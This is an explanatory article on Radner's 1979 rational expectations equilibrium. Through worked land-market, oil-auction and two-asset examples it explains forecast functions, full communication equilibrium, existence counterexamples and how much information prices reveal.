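# Radner's Rational Expectations Equilibrium and Its Use as a Baseline for Stable Outcomes

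## Markets and games in which other people's choices carry information

People who trade with one another rarely know the same things, and a market price can reveal some of what they know. A rational expectations equilibrium, as the economist Roy Radner defined it in 1979, is a model of a market in which everyone has already learned what they can from the price and still wants to trade as they do. Radner (1927–2022) took a doctorate in mathematical statistics at Chicago and worked at Berkeley, Bell Laboratories and New York University. *In Memoriam* (2022), his obituary from the Society for the Advancement of Economic Theory, counts this equilibrium among the ideas that economists who study uncertainty and finance now use routinely. The question behind it arose in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when theorists began to put expectations and private information into general equilibrium theory,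 the study of how all markets clear together, as Beth Allen and James Jordan recount in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1998).

A buyer has inspected some land and plans to buy thirty hectares at $30,000 each, but the price then rises to $50,000. On the usual view of demand, she should now buy less. But whoever is pushing the price up may have a survey of the minerals under the soil, so the higher price is also a reason to think the land is worth more, and perhaps to buy as much as she first planned.

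When a firm strikes oil on one tract of seabed, the US government may later auction the tract next to it as a drainage lease. The firm with wells next door knows far more about the new tract than outsiders, who have only seismic surveys and whatever production they can observe. Hendricks and Porter's *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* examines these auctions from 1959 to 1969. In sales off Louisiana and Texas, drainage tracts were worth $13.5 million on average, against $5.3 million for tracts in undrilled areas, yet they drew fewer bidders (2.7 against 3.5) and left the winners nearly four times the profit. Outsiders had good reason to hold back, since the neighbouring firms won most of the profitable tracts and outsiders earned about zero.

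### States, signals and prices

In economics, the state is the set of facts that affect payoffs and that some or all people do not know when they choose. For the land buyer, the state is whether there is ore under the ground. A signal is the private information one person receives before choosing, such as a survey report, and the joint signal is the list of everyone's signals.

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a state given a signal equals the probability of the state before the signal (the prior), times the probability of the signal in that state, divided by the overall probability of the signal. Suppose that one area in four has ore, and that a survey always reads "good" where there is ore but also reads "good" in a third of the barren areas. The probability of a good reading is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, and the probability of ore after a good reading is 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2. After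 a bad reading it is zero. If a hectare is worth $120,000 with ore and $40,000 without, its expected value is $60,000 without a survey, $80,000 after a good reading and $40,000 after a bad one.

In this theory, people use such beliefs to maximise expected utility. They weight the payoff of each choice in each state by the probability of that state, add up the results, and take the choice with the highest total. Suppose a person who buys x hectares at price p receives vx − px − x²/2, where v is what a hectare turns out to be worth and x²/2 represents the growing cost of looking after more land. The best x is the expected value of a hectare minus its price.

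A price clears the market when the amounts people want at that price add up to the amount on sale. Each person takes the price as given, which makes sense if there are many traders. Suppose there are many mining companies, all with the same survey, and an equal number of outside buyers with no survey, and that forty hectares are on sale for each pair of one company and one buyer. If the outsiders ignore what they could infer from the price, they still value land at 60, and the clearing price p solves (E − p) + (60 − p) = 40, where E is 80 or 40 depending on the survey.

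| Survey reads | Clearing price ($000) | Hectares per company | Hectares per outside buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Bad | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The outsiders get most of the land exactly when it is barren. At a price of 30, each of them expects a payoff of $450,000 but loses $150,000, because land at that price never has ore under it. In auctions, this problem is called the winner's curse, where a bid tends to win when better-informed rivals place a low value on the prize.

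### Games and Bayes Nash equilibrium

With only a handful of bidders, each has to think about what the others will do, so the natural tool is game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by switching while the others keep to theirs. Private information complicates this because how a firm should bid depends on what it thinks its rival knows, what it thinks the rival thinks about the firm itself, and so on. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) blamed this endless chain of expectations about expectations for the subject's slow progress and found a way around it.

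Harsanyi imagines that chance moves first. A lottery settles everything that anyone is unsure about, including how much each player gets to know, and each player then sees only their own part of the result, called their signal. All players know the odds. From those odds and their own signal, they can use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe about the state and about everyone else's signals, and the same calculation gives the chain of expectations about one another's expectations. Economists call the shared odds a common prior. It is restrictive because it means that two people can disagree only because they have seen different things. Harsanyi treated it as an assumption and also extended the theory to cases where it fails.

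In such a game, a strategy specifies an action for every signal the player might receive. In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy, given their own signal and the other players' strategies. Players choose before seeing one another's actions.

In the equilibrium of the oil auctions, outsiders sometimes bid against the neighbour even though it knows more than they do. If they never bid, the neighbour would offer only the minimum price, and an outsider could make money on average by bidding slightly more. Their bids also have to be unpredictable, because otherwise the neighbour would outbid them on the good tracts and leave them the bad ones.

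For example, suppose there is no minimum price and one neighbour, whose estimate of the tract's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, the neighbour bids half its estimate, and the highest outside bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. An outsider who wins with a bid of 40 can conclude that the neighbour bid less than 40, so the neighbour's estimate was below 80. Estimates below 80 average 40, so the outsider breaks even, as it would with any other winning bid in the range. If the neighbour bids b, it wins with probability b/50. With an estimate of h, its expected profit is therefore (h − b) × b/50, which is largest when b is half of h.

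Hendricks and Porter found bidding that is consistent with this model. At least one outsider bid in 69 percent of the auctions, and outsiders roughly broke even. But the model has a single informed firm, while about two-thirds of the tracts had several neighbours, and competition between them should have eliminated their profits. Of 74 tracts with more than one neighbour, only 17 drew bids from two or more neighbours. Hendricks and Porter take this, among other evidence, as a sign that the neighbours were coordinating.

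The outsider in this equilibrium considers in advance what winning would mean, but she cannot see the neighbour's bid and then change her own. Minelli and Polemarchakis (2001), in *Information at equilibrium*, call this part of Harsanyi's formulation naive because it treats moves as literally simultaneous, so nobody can learn from what others do in the same round. In the oil auctions, outsiders lost money on the tracts where no neighbour bid and made money on those where one did. They could have used the neighbours' bids to decide which tracts to avoid, but the bids were sealed. In a market, everyone can see the price while they are still deciding.

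### What people know, and what they know that others know

Theorists describe what each person knows with an information partition. They list the possible states, in enough detail to specify what each person sees, and group the states that a given person cannot tell apart into cells. The land market has three states: ore with a good survey, no ore with a good survey, and no ore with a bad survey. A mining company's partition puts the first two in one cell and the third in another. An outsider's partition puts all three in a single cell. If she works out that a price of 50 goes with a good survey and 30 with a bad one, seeing the price gives her the same partition as the company.

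A person's plan of action cannot differ between two states in the same cell, because the person would not know which version to follow. Radner built this requirement into his 1968 and 1972 models. Allen and Jordan point out that, as a result, people can trade only on events that both sides can observe.

An event is a set of states, and a person knows an event when every state in their current cell belongs to it. Two people can both know an event without one knowing that the other does, as an example in Rasmusen's *Notes on Common Knowledge* (2009) shows. There are seven states. Alpha's partition is {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6,7} and Beta's is {1,3}, {2,4}, {5,6,7}. The event is {1,2,3,7}, and the true state is 1. Alpha can narrow the state down to 1 or 2, both of which belong to the event, so Alpha knows it. Beta can narrow the state down to 1 or 3, so Beta knows it too. But Alpha can't rule out state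 2, where Beta would be unable to rule out state 4, which is outside the event, so Alpha does not know that Beta knows the event.

An event E is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. If K(E) is the set of states in which everybody knows E, then E is common knowledge in the states that belong to every set in the sequence K(E), K(K(E)), and so on. In 1976 Robert Aumann gave economists a quicker test, which uses the finest partition that is at least as coarse as each person's. E is common knowledge exactly when the partition's cell containing the true state lies wholly inside E. For Alpha and Beta that partition is {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7}, and state 4 is outside the event, so they do not have common knowledge of it. If Beta is replaced by Gamma, who can tell states 1 to 4 apart, the cell shrinks to {1,2}. Alpha and Gamma do have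 common knowledge of the event, although Alpha has learned nothing new about the state.

People may act differently when a fact is common knowledge than when everyone merely knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes an old puzzle about diners at a barbecue, some of whom have sauce on their faces. Each can see every face but their own. If two are messy, everyone already knows that somebody is, but nobody wipes. Then the cook announces that at least one face is messy and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody wipes at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if the other were the only messy one, that person would have seen only clean faces and wiped immediately, so both wipe at the second ring. Everyone already knew what the cook announced, but the announcement made it common knowledge, and only then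 could diners learn from each other's inaction.

### The circle

The land prices in the table depend on outsiders ignoring what the price means. Suppose the outsiders have now watched a number of sales and noticed that land priced at 50 has ore half the time, while land priced at 30 never does. The next time the price is 50, they value a hectare at 80 and want thirty hectares instead of ten. The company also wants thirty, but only forty are on sale, so 50 no longer clears the market. At 30, outsiders now expect barren land, each side wants ten hectares, and half the land goes unsold. Prices therefore have to change, and the pattern the outsiders correctly learned applies only to prices that the market will not produce again.

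What people can learn from a price depends on how they trade, and how they trade depends on what they think the price tells them. Radner's equilibrium requires those beliefs to be correct given the trading they lead to.

Allen and Jordan trace a simpler version of this problem to Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who observed in 1954 that an economic forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts. If producers expect a steep rise in price, they invest and produce more, and the price then rises by less than they expected. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a forecast can still be right after people act on it, provided the outcome responds continuously to the forecast and stays within bounds. They used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies, for example, that a continuous function from a closed interval into itself maps at least one point to itself. When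 the function maps each forecast to the outcome it produces, such a point is a forecast that comes true.

The land buyer does not know what the survey found, so one correct number would not be enough for her. She needs to know what she can infer about the findings from each possible price, and those inferences must stay correct after she and all the other outsiders start trading on them.

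## Radner's definition of rational expectations equilibrium

Suppose the outsiders in the land market expect a price of 60 (in thousands of dollars a hectare) after a good survey and 20 after a bad one. They then value a hectare at 80 when they see 60 and at 40 when they see 20, just as the companies do. At either price, each side wants twenty hectares. Forty are on sale, so both prices clear the market and the outsiders' expectation is correct. An outsider now makes $200,000 whatever the survey finds. When she ignored what the price meant, she made $250,000 after a good survey and lost $150,000 after a bad one.

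*Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (Radner, 1979) gave a general definition of this equilibrium for markets where traders have different information about the assets. Traders can learn from prices only if they have some idea how prices depend on all traders' information. That relationship itself results from their trading, which is why Radner called the equilibrium one of rational expectations.

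### The forecast function

Radner starts with traders who use only their own signals. Each joint signal leads to a set of demands, and so to a clearing price. Different joint signals usually lead to different prices, so a trader who watches the market long enough can learn which prices go with which information.

People do make such inferences. Glasner (2018) recounts in *Hayek, Radner and Rational-Expectations Equilibrium* that in 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out which chemicals went into the hydrogen bomb by looking for companies whose share prices had risen too fast for any other explanation. Defence officials confiscated and destroyed his paper.

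One observer with a small account can profit from a pattern like this without disturbing it. If many traders use it, prices change, as they did in the land market. They can then study the new prices and trade on what they find, but that may change prices again.

Radner's equilibrium is a pattern that stays correct when all traders use it. He calls the traders' idea of the pattern a forecast function, which maps each joint signal to a price. In the land market, it maps good to 60 and bad to 20. Traders use the function in reverse, inferring from the current price which joint signals could have produced it. The function is self-fulfilling if, when all traders use it this way, the market clears at the price it gives for each joint signal.

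Radner's definition requires only that the forecast function need no further revision. Glasner describes the equilibrium as the result of successive revisions, in which traders see a surprising price, change their expectations and so move the price again. That is a natural account of how a market might reach the equilibrium, but it is not part of the definition.

### The formal condition

Suppose there are n traders. Trader i's signal is sᵢ, and the joint signal is s = (s₁, …, sₙ). We assume that only finitely many joint signals are possible. A forecast function φ gives a price φ(s) for each joint signal. If there are several assets, φ(s) is a list of prices.

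A trader with signal sᵢ who sees price p can rule out every joint signal that does not contain sᵢ, and every joint signal to which φ gives a price other than p. She applies Bayes' rule to the ones that are left. She then picks the holdings that maximise her expected utility among those she can afford at p. Her excess demand, zᵢ(p, sᵢ, φ), is what she wants to hold minus what she already has. The forecast function φ is a rational expectations equilibrium if

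z₁(φ(s), s₁, φ) + … + zₙ(φ(s), sₙ, φ) = 0 for every joint signal s.

The price affects what traders believe as well as what they pay, so φ appears inside each trader's demand. As a result, one cannot find the clearing price for each joint signal separately. If φ assigns the same price to two joint signals, some traders can no longer tell the signals apart, and their demand changes at both.

Markets must clear at every joint signal, however unlikely, not just on average. In terms of partitions, the price groups together all the joint signals that lead to it, and each trader combines that grouping with her own partition. If two joint signals give her the same private signal and the same price, she must buy the same amounts in both. *Aggregate Preferred Correspondence and the Existence of a MREE* (2012) contrasts this with a variant in which traders judge each option by its worst case instead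 of its average, and purchases may differ even between situations that a trader cannot tell apart.

To use the forecast function, a trader needs to know the function and have some view of how likely the joint signals are. She does not need to know anyone else's tastes, wealth or reasoning. But the function depends on everyone's tastes and wealth, so she would need to know all of them to calculate it from scratch. She might instead learn it from experience. *Rational expectations in microeconomic models* (Jordan and Radner, 1982) discusses ways in which traders could build their expectations from repeated observation of the market.

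### Full communication equilibrium

It is often easier to find the equilibrium by first supposing that all traders truthfully share their signals before the market opens. Everyone then knows the joint signal s, and some price φ*(s) clears the market. The prices for every joint signal make up what Radner calls a full communication equilibrium. In the land market, these prices are 60 and 20.

Traders who already know everyone's signals have nothing to learn from the price, so finding these prices involves no circularity. Each joint signal gives an ordinary market that one can solve separately.

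Now suppose that the traders keep their signals to themselves but use φ* as their forecast function. Suppose also that φ* is revealing, meaning that it gives a different price for every joint signal. When the joint signal is s, every trader can infer s from the price φ*(s). They therefore have the same beliefs as if they had shared their signals, and they face the same price, so they want the same holdings. Those holdings cleared the market under full communication, so they clear it now. This is true for every s, so a revealing full communication equilibrium is a rational expectations equilibrium.

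Conversely, if a rational expectations equilibrium is revealing, every trader learns the joint signal, so its prices would also clear the market under full communication.

If φ* gives the same price for two joint signals, the argument may fail. Traders who see that price cannot tell which joint signal occurred, so they may want different amounts than they would if they knew. Some markets have no rational expectations equilibrium for this reason, though Radner proved that, with finitely many joint signals, his model of asset trading generically has a revealing equilibrium.

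The definition does not require prices to be revealing. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) begins, as Radner does, with an equilibrium in which nobody learns from the price, and then looks for a price function that stays the same when everybody learns from it. In the paper's main example, a measure of the information that prices fail to reveal is still 0.088 after traders have learned what they can. The measure would be zero if prices revealed everything.

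### An example with two assets

Suppose there are two traders, two assets and two equally likely states. Each trader starts with one unit of each asset. The traders stand for two large groups, so they take prices as given. The informed trader learns the state before trading and the uninformed trader gets no signal, so there is one joint signal for each state.

A trader who ends up with x₁ units of the first asset and x₂ of the second has utility a log x₁ + (1 − a) log x₂. The weight a on the first asset depends on the state. For the informed trader it is 0.6 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. For the uninformed trader it is 0.7 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2.

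Only relative prices matter, so let the two prices add up to 1 and write p for the price of the first asset. Each trader's initial holdings are then worth p + (1 − p) = 1. With logarithmic utility, a trader whose weight on the first asset is a does best to spend a share a of their wealth on it, which buys a/p units. A trader who does not know the state uses the average of the possible weights. There are two units of the first asset in total, so its market clears when the two traders' demands add up to 2, which makes p the average of their weights. The market for the second asset then clears too, because both traders spend all their wealth.

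If the uninformed trader ignores what she could infer from the price, her weight is 0.5 in both states. The price is then (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 in state 1 and (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 in state 2.

These prices differ, so she can learn the state from them, and once she does, neither price clears the market. At 0.55 she knows it is state 1, so her weight is 0.7 and she wants 0.7/0.55 = 1.27 units. The informed trader wants 0.6/0.55 = 1.09, so together they want 2.36 units, but there are only two. At 0.45 she knows it is state 2 and wants 0.67 units, the informed trader wants 0.89, and nearly half a unit goes unsold.

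Under full communication, the price is (0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65 in state 1 and (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35 in state 2. Because these prices differ, traders can infer the state from the price, and the pair is a rational expectations equilibrium. An uninformed trader who sees 0.65 infers state 1 and wants 0.7/0.65 ≈ 1.08 units. The informed trader wants 0.6/0.65 ≈ 0.92 units, so total demand is two units.

| State | Prices | Price of first asset | Units held by informed trader | Units held by uninformed trader |
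|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naive | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 1 | Equilibrium | 0.65 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 2 | Naive | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 2 | Equilibrium | 0.35 | 1.14 | 0.86 |

Learning from the price reverses the direction of trade. At the naive prices, the uninformed trader sells some of the first asset in state 1, when she has the most use for it, and buys more in state 2, when she has the least. In equilibrium, she buys it in state 1 and sells it in state 2.

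No other forecast function satisfies Radner's definition in this market. If a function gives the two states different prices, the uninformed trader learns the state, and only 0.65 and 0.35 clear the market. If it gives both states the same price, she learns nothing and her weight stays at 0.5. But the market then clears at 0.55 in one state and 0.45 in the other, which contradicts the function's single price.

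### Shared forecasts and different probabilities

The weights in this example could also be probabilities. Suppose that each unit of the first asset pays a dollar if a company wins a contract, that each unit of the second pays a dollar if it loses, and that traders care about the logarithm of the money they end up with. Then a is the probability a trader assigns to the company winning. In state 1 the informed trader puts it at 60 percent. The uninformed trader puts it at 70 percent even after learning the state from the price, so the two disagree despite having the same information.

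Radner lets each trader have their own subjective probabilities, whereas under the common prior in Harsanyi's games, two people who had seen the same signals would have to agree. Radner's traders must, however, share the same forecast function. They can disagree about what a good survey implies for the value of the land, but they must all be right that a price of 60 goes with a good survey.

They can also disagree about how likely the joint signals are. Suppose the uninformed trader thinks state 1 has an 80 percent chance instead of 50. If she ignores the price, her average weight rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the naive prices rise to 0.61 and 0.51. The equilibrium prices stay at 0.65 and 0.35, because she learns the state from them and no longer needs the odds. This holds as long as she thinks both states are possible.

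### Muth's and Lucas's rational expectations

Most economists use "rational expectations" in a sense that goes back to Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). He hypothesized that people's expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory." *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) suggests that "model-consistent" may be a better name for such expectations.

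Muth's main example is a crop that farmers must plant before they know what it will sell for. All prices and quantities here are deviations from their normal levels. Consumers buy −βp when the price is p, and farmers produce γpᵉ + u, where pᵉ is the price they expected when they planted and u is a shock, such as bad weather, that averages zero. Setting purchases equal to production gives p = −(γ/β)pᵉ − u/β, so the theory predicts an average price of −(γ/β)pᵉ. If farmers expect what the theory predicts, then pᵉ = −(γ/β)pᵉ. Since β and γ are positive, pᵉ must be zero, which means farmers expect the normal price.

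In the older cobweb model, farmers expect this year's price to continue. If γ/β is 0.8 and a bad harvest pushes the price 10 above normal, they plant too much, and next year's price is 8 below normal. They then plant too little, and the following year's price is 6.4 above normal. Muth argued that if the theory's predictions were much better than the farmers', someone who knew the theory could profit by speculating or selling forecasts until the opportunity disappeared.

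Muth's farmers forecast a future price from past information and do not use the current price to find out what other people know. Even when Muth considers a market in which some firms, whom he calls insiders, get information one period before the others, the slower firms forecast from older data and do not try to work out what the insiders have learned. Muth also requires only that forecasts be centred on the theory's prediction, so individual firms can make mistakes as long as the mistakes largely cancel out. Radner's definition is stricter because it has every trader use the correct forecast function.

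Lucas (1972), in *Expectations and the Neutrality of Money*, comes much closer to Radner, because people in his model do learn from the current price. Young people produce goods and sell them for money to old people in two separate markets. The government multiplies the money supply by a random factor x, and the young divide at random between the markets, with θ measuring how many go to a given one. The young see only the price in their own market. That price depends on x/θ, so 10 percent more money raises it as much as having an eleventh fewer producers. Producing more makes sense only in the second case, because in the first all prices are rising. The young cannot tell the two cases apart, so they increase production somewhat in both, and extra money affects output even though everyone behaves optimally. If θ never varied, the young could infer x exactly from the price, and extra money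 would change only prices.

Lucas defines his equilibrium as a price function on the possible states, and his traders draw correct inferences from it, much as Radner's do from a forecast function. But only the young in Lucas's model have a real decision to make, and all the young in one market have the same information, so none has a private signal for the others to infer. They use the price to learn about money and the number of producers. Radner's definition covers many traders who each know something different and all try to learn from a price they jointly produce.

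### Radner's equilibrium of 1972

Seven years earlier, Radner's *Existence of Equilibrium of Plans, Prices, and Price Expectations* (1972) had defined a different equilibrium, which economists often call "Radner equilibrium." HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, uses the name this way and dates Radner's first formal version of rational expectations equilibrium to 1967.

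In Radner's 1972 model, markets open at a series of dates, and people cannot arrange all their future trades today, so they have to form expectations about later prices. A farmer and a miller might both expect wheat to sell for 4 after a wet summer and 7 after a dry one. They must agree on these prices, but they may disagree about how likely a dry summer is. In equilibrium, each person's plan is the best one for them given current prices and the shared expectations, and the plans are consistent, so markets clear at every date, whatever happens.

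The 1979 definition also combines shared price expectations with different probabilities. But in the 1972 equilibrium, everyone has the same information about events such as the weather. The farmer and the miller both see that the summer was dry and use their expectations to work out the price, so they never have to infer from the price what somebody else knows.

Later work on continuous trading uses "Radner equilibrium" in the 1972 sense. In *Existence of an endogenously complete equilibrium driven by a diffusion* (2013), a "complete Radner equilibrium" consists of asset prices and consumption plans for people who trade stocks over time to turn their incomes into the consumption they want.

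Radner later wrote that this approach seems to require "a capacity for imagination and computation far beyond what is realistic." Glasner (2017), in *Roy Radner and the Equilibrium of Plans, Prices and Price Expectations*, quotes the remark and replies that the traders' abilities are irrelevant to the definition. Traders' plans fit together equally well whether their expectations agree by luck or because they worked everything out. The 1979 definition likewise requires traders to use the right forecast function but does not specify how they came to have it. Still, luck is a poor reason to expect such an equilibrium in practice, since each trader would need to be right about the meaning of every possible price.

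### How it differs from Bayes Nash equilibrium

In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, people choose before they see what the others do. We can turn the two-asset market into such a game. Suppose traders sell their initial holdings for a total of 1 and must divide that money between the assets before they see any price. There are many traders of each type, so no single order affects the price.

With logarithmic utility, the uninformed trader's best plan is to spend 0.5 on each asset, even if she knows which price goes with which state, because she has to place the same order in both states. Informed traders spend 0.6 on the first asset in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. The prices are 0.55 and 0.45, the same as the naive prices, and the orders form a Bayes Nash equilibrium.

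When the uninformed trader sees the price of 0.55, she learns that it is state 1 and wishes she had spent 0.7 on the first asset. Her order was the best she could place with what she knew at the time, so the game is still in equilibrium. Radner's definition rules this outcome out because it requires traders to be content with their choices after learning from the price.

This requirement can also apply to outcomes other than prices. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) restates Radner's equilibrium as a mapping from people's information to the outcomes they can observe, such that nobody wants to change their action after seeing the outcome. This mapping applies to the outcome as a whole, so one player's action can also vary with what the others know, whereas in a Bayes Nash equilibrium it depends only on the player's own signal (and perhaps a private coin toss).

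## When such an equilibrium exists and what its prices reveal

Some markets have no forecast function that satisfies Radner's definition. The two-asset market becomes one of them if the informed trader's weights on the first asset stay at 0.6 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, while the uninformed trader's weights change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6. The first asset is now more useful to the informed trader in state 1 and to the uninformed trader in state 2. The clearing price is still the average of the two traders' weights.

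If a forecast function gives the two states different prices, the uninformed trader learns the state. The market then clears at (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5 in state 1 and (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5 in state 2, so the prices are equal, contradicting the forecast. If the function gives both states the same price, she learns nothing and her weight stays at 0.5. The market then clears at 0.55 in state 1 and 0.45 in state 2, which again contradicts the forecast. These are the only two cases, so this market has no equilibrium.

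At a price of 0.5, the informed trader wants 1.2 units in state 1 and 0.8 in state 2, which leaves 0.8 and 1.2 for the uninformed trader. She would want those amounts if she knew the state, but she can learn the state only from the price, which is 0.5 in both states.

Grunberg and Modigliani could prove that a correct forecast exists because the outcome in their setting responds continuously to the forecast. Here the response jumps when the two forecast prices become equal. If the forecast prices are 0.51 and 0.49, the uninformed trader can tell the states apart, and her weight in state 1 is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 however close the prices are, as long as they differ, but is 0.5 when they are equal.

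### Kreps's counterexample

David Kreps and Jerry Green both published counterexamples to existence in 1977. De Castro, Pesce and Yannelis (2019), in *A new approach to the rational expectations equilibrium*, work through Kreps's with numbers. A risky asset's payoff is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean of either 4 or 5. Only one of the two traders knows the mean. Both have the utility function −e^(−c), where c is consumption, so a trader who knows that the mean is m wants to hold m − p units at price p. The informed trader starts with nothing. The uninformed trader starts with two units if the mean is 4 and four units if it is 5.

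If both traders knew the mean, they would want 2(m − p) units between them. With a mean of 4 and two units to hold, the price would be 3. With a mean of 5 and four units to hold, it would also be 3, because the extra supply lowers the price by as much as the higher mean raises it. So the uninformed trader cannot infer the mean from the price. If she does not know the mean, she has to sell the same amount in both cases, but at any given price the informed trader wants one unit more when the mean is 5. No single price can clear the market in both cases.

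This version awkwardly requires that the uninformed trader not know how much of the asset she owns, since knowing whether she has two units or four would reveal the mean. She might, for example, own a share of an estate that lawyers have not yet divided. The two-asset market does not need this assumption, and Zame (2006), in *Information and Markets*, teaches nearly the same example with weights of two-thirds and one-third.

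### Radner's existence theorem

If the higher mean in Kreps's market were 5.1 instead of 5, the full communication prices would be 3 and 3.1. The uninformed trader could learn the mean from these prices, and the market would have an equilibrium. Radner proved that when there are only finitely many joint signals, the cases without an equilibrium are exceptional in this way.

Radner's theorem concerns traders who exchange assets with uncertain payoffs. Their tastes are held fixed and, as de Castro and colleagues explain, two economies count as different if traders assign different probabilities to the states after some joint signal. Generically, such an economy has a revealing rational expectations equilibrium, meaning that the exceptions form a set whose closure has measure zero. If the probabilities were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of getting an exception would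 be zero.

A revealing full communication equilibrium is always a rational expectations equilibrium, so it is enough to show that two joint signals rarely lead to the same full communication price. Suppose there are K assets. Only relative prices matter, so there are K − 1 unknown prices. If the markets for all but one asset clear, the last one clears too, so there are also K − 1 equations for each joint signal. If the same prices had to clear the market at two joint signals, there would be 2(K − 1) equations but only K − 1 unknowns, and the extra equations could hold only by coincidence.

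A small change in beliefs can end the coincidence. Under full communication, traders know which joint signal occurred, so changing the probabilities they assign after s changes their demand at s but not at t. In the two-asset market, if the uninformed trader's weights are a₁ and a₂, the full communication prices are (0.6 + a₁)/2 and (0.4 + a₂)/2. These are equal only if a₂ = a₁ + 0.2, which holds for the pair (0.4, 0.6) but not for (0.7, 0.3). The pairs that satisfy this equation form a line in the square of all possible pairs, so they take up none of its area.

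With more joint signals, more pairs might share a price. Ten signals make 45 pairs, and each pair rules out another thin set of economies, like a line in a plane. Any finite number of lines has zero total area, but if there are infinitely many joint signals, the lines together can cover a positive area.

### Prices that are almost equal

Suppose the uninformed trader's weight in state 1 is 0.41 instead of 0.4. The market now has an equilibrium, with a price of 0.505 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. She holds 0.81 units at the first price and 1.2 at the second, so a 1 percent difference in price has to change her holding by almost half.

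If she cannot see that difference, she uses her average weight, 0.505, and the market clears at about 0.55 and 0.45. She can tell those prices apart, and once she does, they no longer clear the market. If nobody can distinguish prices less than 0.01 apart, the line of exceptions in the square widens into a band that covers 3.2 percent of its area. That share is small, but the theorem's claim that the exceptions have measure zero depends on traders being able to read prices with unlimited precision.

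Random errors by traders can restore the equilibrium. Two of Allen's 1985 papers, which Allen and Jordan cite in their retrospective, study the existence of equilibrium when traders observe prices with noise. In the earlier example with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, if there are many uninformed traders who each misread the price slightly, more of them identify the state correctly when the two prices are further apart. Their average weight changes gradually as the prices move together, so the jump disappears. If 90 percent of them get the state right when the prices are 0.036 apart, and all of them allow for their own error rate, their average weight is 0.436 in state 1 and 0.564 in state 2. The market then clears at 0.518 and 0.482, which are 0.036 apart, as assumed.

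### Signals that vary continuously

A seismic reading can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many possible signals. Whether an equilibrium exists then depends on how the number of variables needed to describe the joint signal compares with the number of relative prices.

If the joint signal can be described by few enough numbers, the result is much like Radner's. Allen (1981), in *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty*, shows that revealing equilibria exist generically when traders' characteristics vary within a set whose dimension is low enough relative to the number of commodities. Suppose the signal is one number and there are three relative prices. As the signal changes, the prices trace a curve through three-dimensional space. If the curve crosses itself, two signals share the same prices, but a slight shift in one part of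 the curve removes the crossing. With two relative prices, the curve lies in a plane and a crossing can survive small shifts, but a signal drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of producing the prices at the crossing.

When traders' information is a single number and there is only one relative price, the lack of an equilibrium need not be a coincidence. Jordan and Radner describe an open set of economies that have no equilibrium, so any sufficiently small change to one of them still leaves it without one.

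To see why, suppose the signal s in the two-asset market can be any number from 0 to 1. The informed trader sees s and puts a weight of 0.4 + 0.2s on the first asset. The uninformed trader would put a weight of 0.5 + 0.2s − 0.4s² on it if she knew s. The full communication price is the average of these two weights, 0.45 + 0.2s(1 − s), which rises from 0.45 to 0.50 as s goes from 0 to a half and then falls back to 0.45 as s goes to 1. Signals of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, both give a price of 0.482.

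Any equilibrium price in this market would have to reveal s. If two signals shared a price, the uninformed trader would want the same amount at both, while the informed trader would want more at the higher signal, so the market could not clear at both. But a price that reveals s must be the full communication price, which does not reveal s, so no equilibrium exists. Slightly different tastes would move the peak of the price curve without removing it, so there would still be no equilibrium.

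This example also makes Radner's theorem for finitely many signals less reassuring. If s can take only 1,000 values, chosen at random, then almost certainly no two of them lead to exactly the same price, so the market has a revealing equilibrium. But all 1,000 prices lie between 0.45 and 0.50, on average 0.00005 apart. A trader who confuses two neighbouring prices may therefore confuse a signal near 0.2 with one near 0.8.

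In the remaining case, signals have more dimensions than there are relative prices. Jordan (1982), in *The generic existence of rational expectations equilibrium in the higher dimensional case*, finds that a "residual" set of these economies has equilibria as close to fully revealing as one likes. A residual set is large in a topological sense but can have measure zero.

One price can reveal two numbers. For example, one could combine 0.37 and 0.52 into 0.3572 by alternating their digits, and anyone who knew the rule could recover both. A price that worked like this would jump as the signals changed, and traders would need to read it to many decimal places. So Jordan's result shows that equilibrium is logically possible in these economies, but it is weak evidence that ordinary traders could use such an equilibrium.

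Many real markets probably belong to this last case, since thousands of traders can each have their own reading while only a few dozen assets trade. The problem is less serious if traders care only about a summary of the readings, such as their average, because prices then need to reveal only that summary.

### Prices that reveal only part of what traders know

With finitely many signals, Radner's counting argument also implies that prices usually reveal all of the traders' information. If two joint signals lead to the same price, at least one trader can tell them apart from her own signal. She will normally want different amounts under each, so the same price cannot clear the market in both cases.

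The exceptions include markets where the informed trader's demand does not depend on her information. Suppose her weight is 0.5 in both states and the uninformed trader's weights are 0.7 and 0.3. A price of 0.5 in both states is an equilibrium that reveals nothing, and each trader keeps one unit of each asset. Prices of 0.6 and 0.4 are also an equilibrium, and they reveal the state. In this second equilibrium, the price varies only because the uninformed trader infers the state from it and adjusts his demand. It is hard to see how the information would get into the price, since the informed trader does not act on it.

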